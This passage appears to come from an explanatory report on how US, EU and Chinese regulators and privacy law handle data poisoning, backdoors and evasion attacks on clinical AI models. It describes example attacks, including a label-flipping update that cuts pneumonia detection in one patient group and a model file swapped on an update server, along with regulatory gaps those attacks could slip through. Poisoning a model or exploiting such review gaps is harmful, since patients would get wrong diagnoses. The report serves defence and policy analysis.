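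A company that applies to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after launch, including a procedure for disclosing those that outsiders report. It must also list the device's software components, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and release patches on a regular schedule, or as soon as possible if a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks. Failing to maintain those processes or release the patches is a prohibited act. FDA can also reject a device, and the guidance gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption to resist a newly discovered threat.

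The duties took effect on 29 March 2023 and apply when a maker submits an application. A model authorised before then is exempt until its maker has to submit a new application, for example to change the model.

The guidance is only advice, so makers can meet the law in other ways. It recommends penetration tests and an analysis of how one attack could harm many patients at once. For an AI model, that analysis could cover an intruder who replaces the model file on the maker's update server.

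The rules suit software flaws better than poisoned data. The list that makers must submit covers software components but not training data. FDA describes a patch as a change to the device's code, but repairing a poisoned model usually means replacing its weights. The guidance also treats an algorithm change as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if it leaves the software's structure and connections unchanged. Retraining on new records seems to fit that description, so the maker could submit much shorter security documents, mainly stating whether the device has critical vulnerabilities and whether any have been fixed. A poisoned update might therefore get less security scrutiny than a new encryption method, although FDA would still consider known security concerns and could review the model's performance separately.

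### FDA's advice on attacks against AI

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) addresses AI more directly, but the agency marked it as a draft and "not for implementation". According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the draft defines data poisoning as deliberately injecting inauthentic or maliciously modified data. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists model evasion, model theft, data leakage, and manipulation of a model's bias among the other threats. Including bias is useful because it covers the label-flipping attack on one group of patients.

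Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency plans to finish this guidance in its 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. Even the final version will be nonbinding. According to 24x7, FDA recognised AAMI CR515, a technical document on the security of machine-learning devices, in February 2026. Makers can already cite it in applications, but no one is obliged to follow it.

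Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 that sets no current expectations, according to The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One idea in the discussion paper is that makers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product. This could help reveal a backdoor in a supplier's model, if the supplier gives the maker enough access.

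Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) warns device makers that security failings can also lead to fraud cases under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that make false claims for government money.

### Approved plans for updating a model

A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a maker expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. A statute gives FDA the power to approve these plans, while FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is advice on how to write one. Once FDA has authorised a plan, any significant change outside its limits legally requires the usual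 review.

Those limits also determine whether a plan would stop a poisoned update. In the invented pneumonia example, the poisoned model still detected 85% of all cases but only 40% of those in the target group. A plan that required only 85% detection overall would let the update through. Adding a requirement of 80% in every sufficiently large group would stop it, but neither plan would reliably stop a backdoor.

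Few devices have such a plan, so most makers have to decide whether a retrained model needs a new application. The most common application is a 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. FDA aims to decide most of these within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. The delay gives the maker a reason to test an update thoroughly and makes it harder for an attacker to change a model repeatedly, but hospitals could wait months for a replacement for a poisoned model.

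Restoring an older version of a model can be much quicker than getting a retrained one cleared. Under FDA's guidance on software changes, a maker generally does not need a new 510(k) if a change only returns a device to its last cleared specification or only strengthens its cybersecurity. Unless the cleared version was itself poisoned, a maker can restore it first and seek clearance for a retrained one later. Hospitals can switch off a model without FDA's permission.

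### The EU's AI Act and device law

The EU's AI Act is more specific about these attacks than any binding US text. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- data poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of the training data;
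- model poisoning, which it describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion, which are inputs designed to make the model err.

The article also covers model flaws and attacks on confidentiality. It requires makers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation, the feedback loop described earlier.

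Article 15 of the AI Act sets no test, attack strength or pass mark, so Abtahi and colleagues are right in a narrow sense that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. But a maker could hardly show that its measures work without some testing, so the Act implies more of a testing requirement than their description suggests.

An AI medical device is high-risk under the EU AI Act if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. The maker can combine the documents required by the two laws, and the same body checks both sets during the device assessment. If the maker described a change in advance and the body assessed it, the change does not count as a substantial modification and does not need a new assessment.

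These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Devices already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

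Until then, makers must follow the Medical Device Regulation, which already requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account, and to specify minimum protections against unauthorised access. It does not mention poisoning or evasion. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed applying the AI Act's high-risk requirements to medical devices through device law instead of directly.

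Another EU law, the European Health Data Space regulation, will make health records from all 27 member states easier to use for research and AI development. Abtahi and colleagues want the Commission's detailed rules, due by March 2027, to include robust aggregation, adversarial testing and security certification for vendors.

### China's guideline and NIST's vocabulary

China's device regulator published a review guideline for AI devices in 2022. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* condenses it into a checklist, which includes how makers will reduce risks such as data contamination and, if applicable, a report on adversarial tests. The article applies the checklist to the public review summary of a breast ultrasound product. The summary covers sensitivity, specificity and how results vary with patients' age and the equipment used, but the article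 mentions no adversarial test. The maker's unpublished submission may include one. In the UK, regulators were still working on a framework for generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

The NIST taxonomy introduced at the start has no legal force in any of these places, but it gives makers, hospitals and regulators a shared vocabulary. With it, a contract can specify tests of white-box evasion and backdoor poisoning instead of vaguely requiring protection against "attacks on AI". Following the taxonomy does not show that a product is secure, because the taxonomy classifies attacks and defences without setting a standard to meet.

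NIST and the AI Act define "model poisoning" slightly differently. NIST's definition includes malicious updates in federated learning, whereas the Act's mentions only pre-trained components. A maliciously altered foundation model fits both definitions, but a malicious update from a hospital fits the Act's less clearly, so a contract should describe the attack as well as name it.

### Clinical tools outside device law

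US device law excludes software for administrative work such as billing and scheduling. It also excludes some decision support software for clinicians, if the software does not analyse medical images or signals and lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that FDA's final guidance of January 2026 keeps this distinction.

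Whether software counts as a medical device depends more on its intended use than on its technology. An AI scribe that only turns a conversation into a note is generally not a device, but software that drafts a report from an X-ray is, because it analyses the image. In 2026, the FDA gave two such products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, a designation that speeds up development and review but does not permit their sale. The exclusion for decision support covers only tools for professionals, so it does not apply to a chatbot that gives patients diagnoses.

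AI tools that device law does not cover can still affect patients and regulated models. A false diagnosis in an AI-written note may become a training label for a device, and an insurer can use a model to deny a treatment without diagnosing anyone. Other laws may apply to these tools. Hospitals, for example, must protect electronic health information from improper alteration even if the software that handles it is not a device. The AI Act also classifies some tools as high-risk whether or not they are devices, including those that triage emergency patients or set prices for health insurance.

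How to regulate models that hospitals build for themselves is disputed. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. EU law already lets hospitals make devices for their own use under certain conditions, and the basic safety requirements still apply.

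### Whether privacy law hides poisoning

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law can protect attackers who poison data. Some attacks, such as their hypothetical scheme with recruited patients, can be detected only by comparing many patients' records. They say that the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restrict such comparisons without consent or another legal basis. A hospital might therefore need evidence of an attack before it could compare the records to look for one.

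HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records for quality assessment and improvement without asking each patient. Its security rules also require hospitals to review records of system activity, such as audit logs. Abtahi and colleagues mention ethics board approval and the removal of patients' identities among the conditions for using data, but these mainly concern research. A hospital that compares its pneumonia labels with radiologists' signed reports to check a model's quality would usually not need either.

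Under the GDPR, consent is one of several possible grounds for using health data. Others cover managing health services and ensuring high standards of quality and safety in care and medical devices, but these depend on EU or national law and so vary between countries. The GDPR also requires organisations to protect data against unauthorised changes and to test their security regularly. It limits decisions that seriously affect a person and are made without human involvement. These limits might apply to software that automatically refuses a patient an appointment, but not normally to software that flags a suspicious record for an employee to check.

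Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge several of these provisions and call the obstacles practical rather than absolute, which is a much weaker claim than saying the law forbids detection. They also write that most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies because of the compliance risk, but they cite a general article on medical privacy rather than a survey of hospitals. Some institutions may avoid these searches for that reason, but there is little evidence of how many do.

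Privacy law is a bigger obstacle when the evidence is spread across several hospitals. HIPAA allows some sharing for quality work, but generally only if both organisations have or had a relationship with the patient. Hospitals can often avoid sharing records by exchanging counts, such as the number of pneumonia cases a model missed in each age group. Counts from a very small group could still identify someone. Counts also would not show that a few hundred patients' notes contain the same phrase, so the scheme with recruited patients remains hard to detect.

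### Who must report an attack

In the US and the EU, the duty to report a poisoned clinical model depends on what the attack did and whose data or device it affected. No general law in either place requires a report for poisoning alone. The table gives the main rules.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device maker | A death or serious injury the device may have contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one if it recurred | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days in some urgent cases |
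| US hospital | A death or serious injury that a device may have contributed to | The maker, and also FDA for a death | 10 working days |
| US hospital | A breach of unprotected health information | Patients and the health department | 60 days, with yearly reports to the department for small breaches |
| EU device maker | A serious incident | National device regulator | 15 days, or less for deaths and serious public health threats |
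| EU hospital covered by cybersecurity law | A significant cyber incident | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| EU hospital | A personal data breach that may put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours |

Under the GDPR, unauthorised alteration of personal data counts as a breach even if nobody steals the data. If an insider changes diagnoses in a training archive that still identifies patients, the change could therefore trigger a duty to report before the model harms anyone. US hospitals have no equivalent duty to report a device malfunction that has injured nobody, but they can report one voluntarily.

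A hospital that suspects poisoning should tell the maker at once, whatever the reporting deadline, because the maker may be the only one who knows which other hospitals use the same version. Device reports cover harm and malfunctions, so a maker must report a model that dangerously misses pneumonia whether the cause is an attacker or a programming error. If nobody identifies the cause, the report will look like one for any other device failure.
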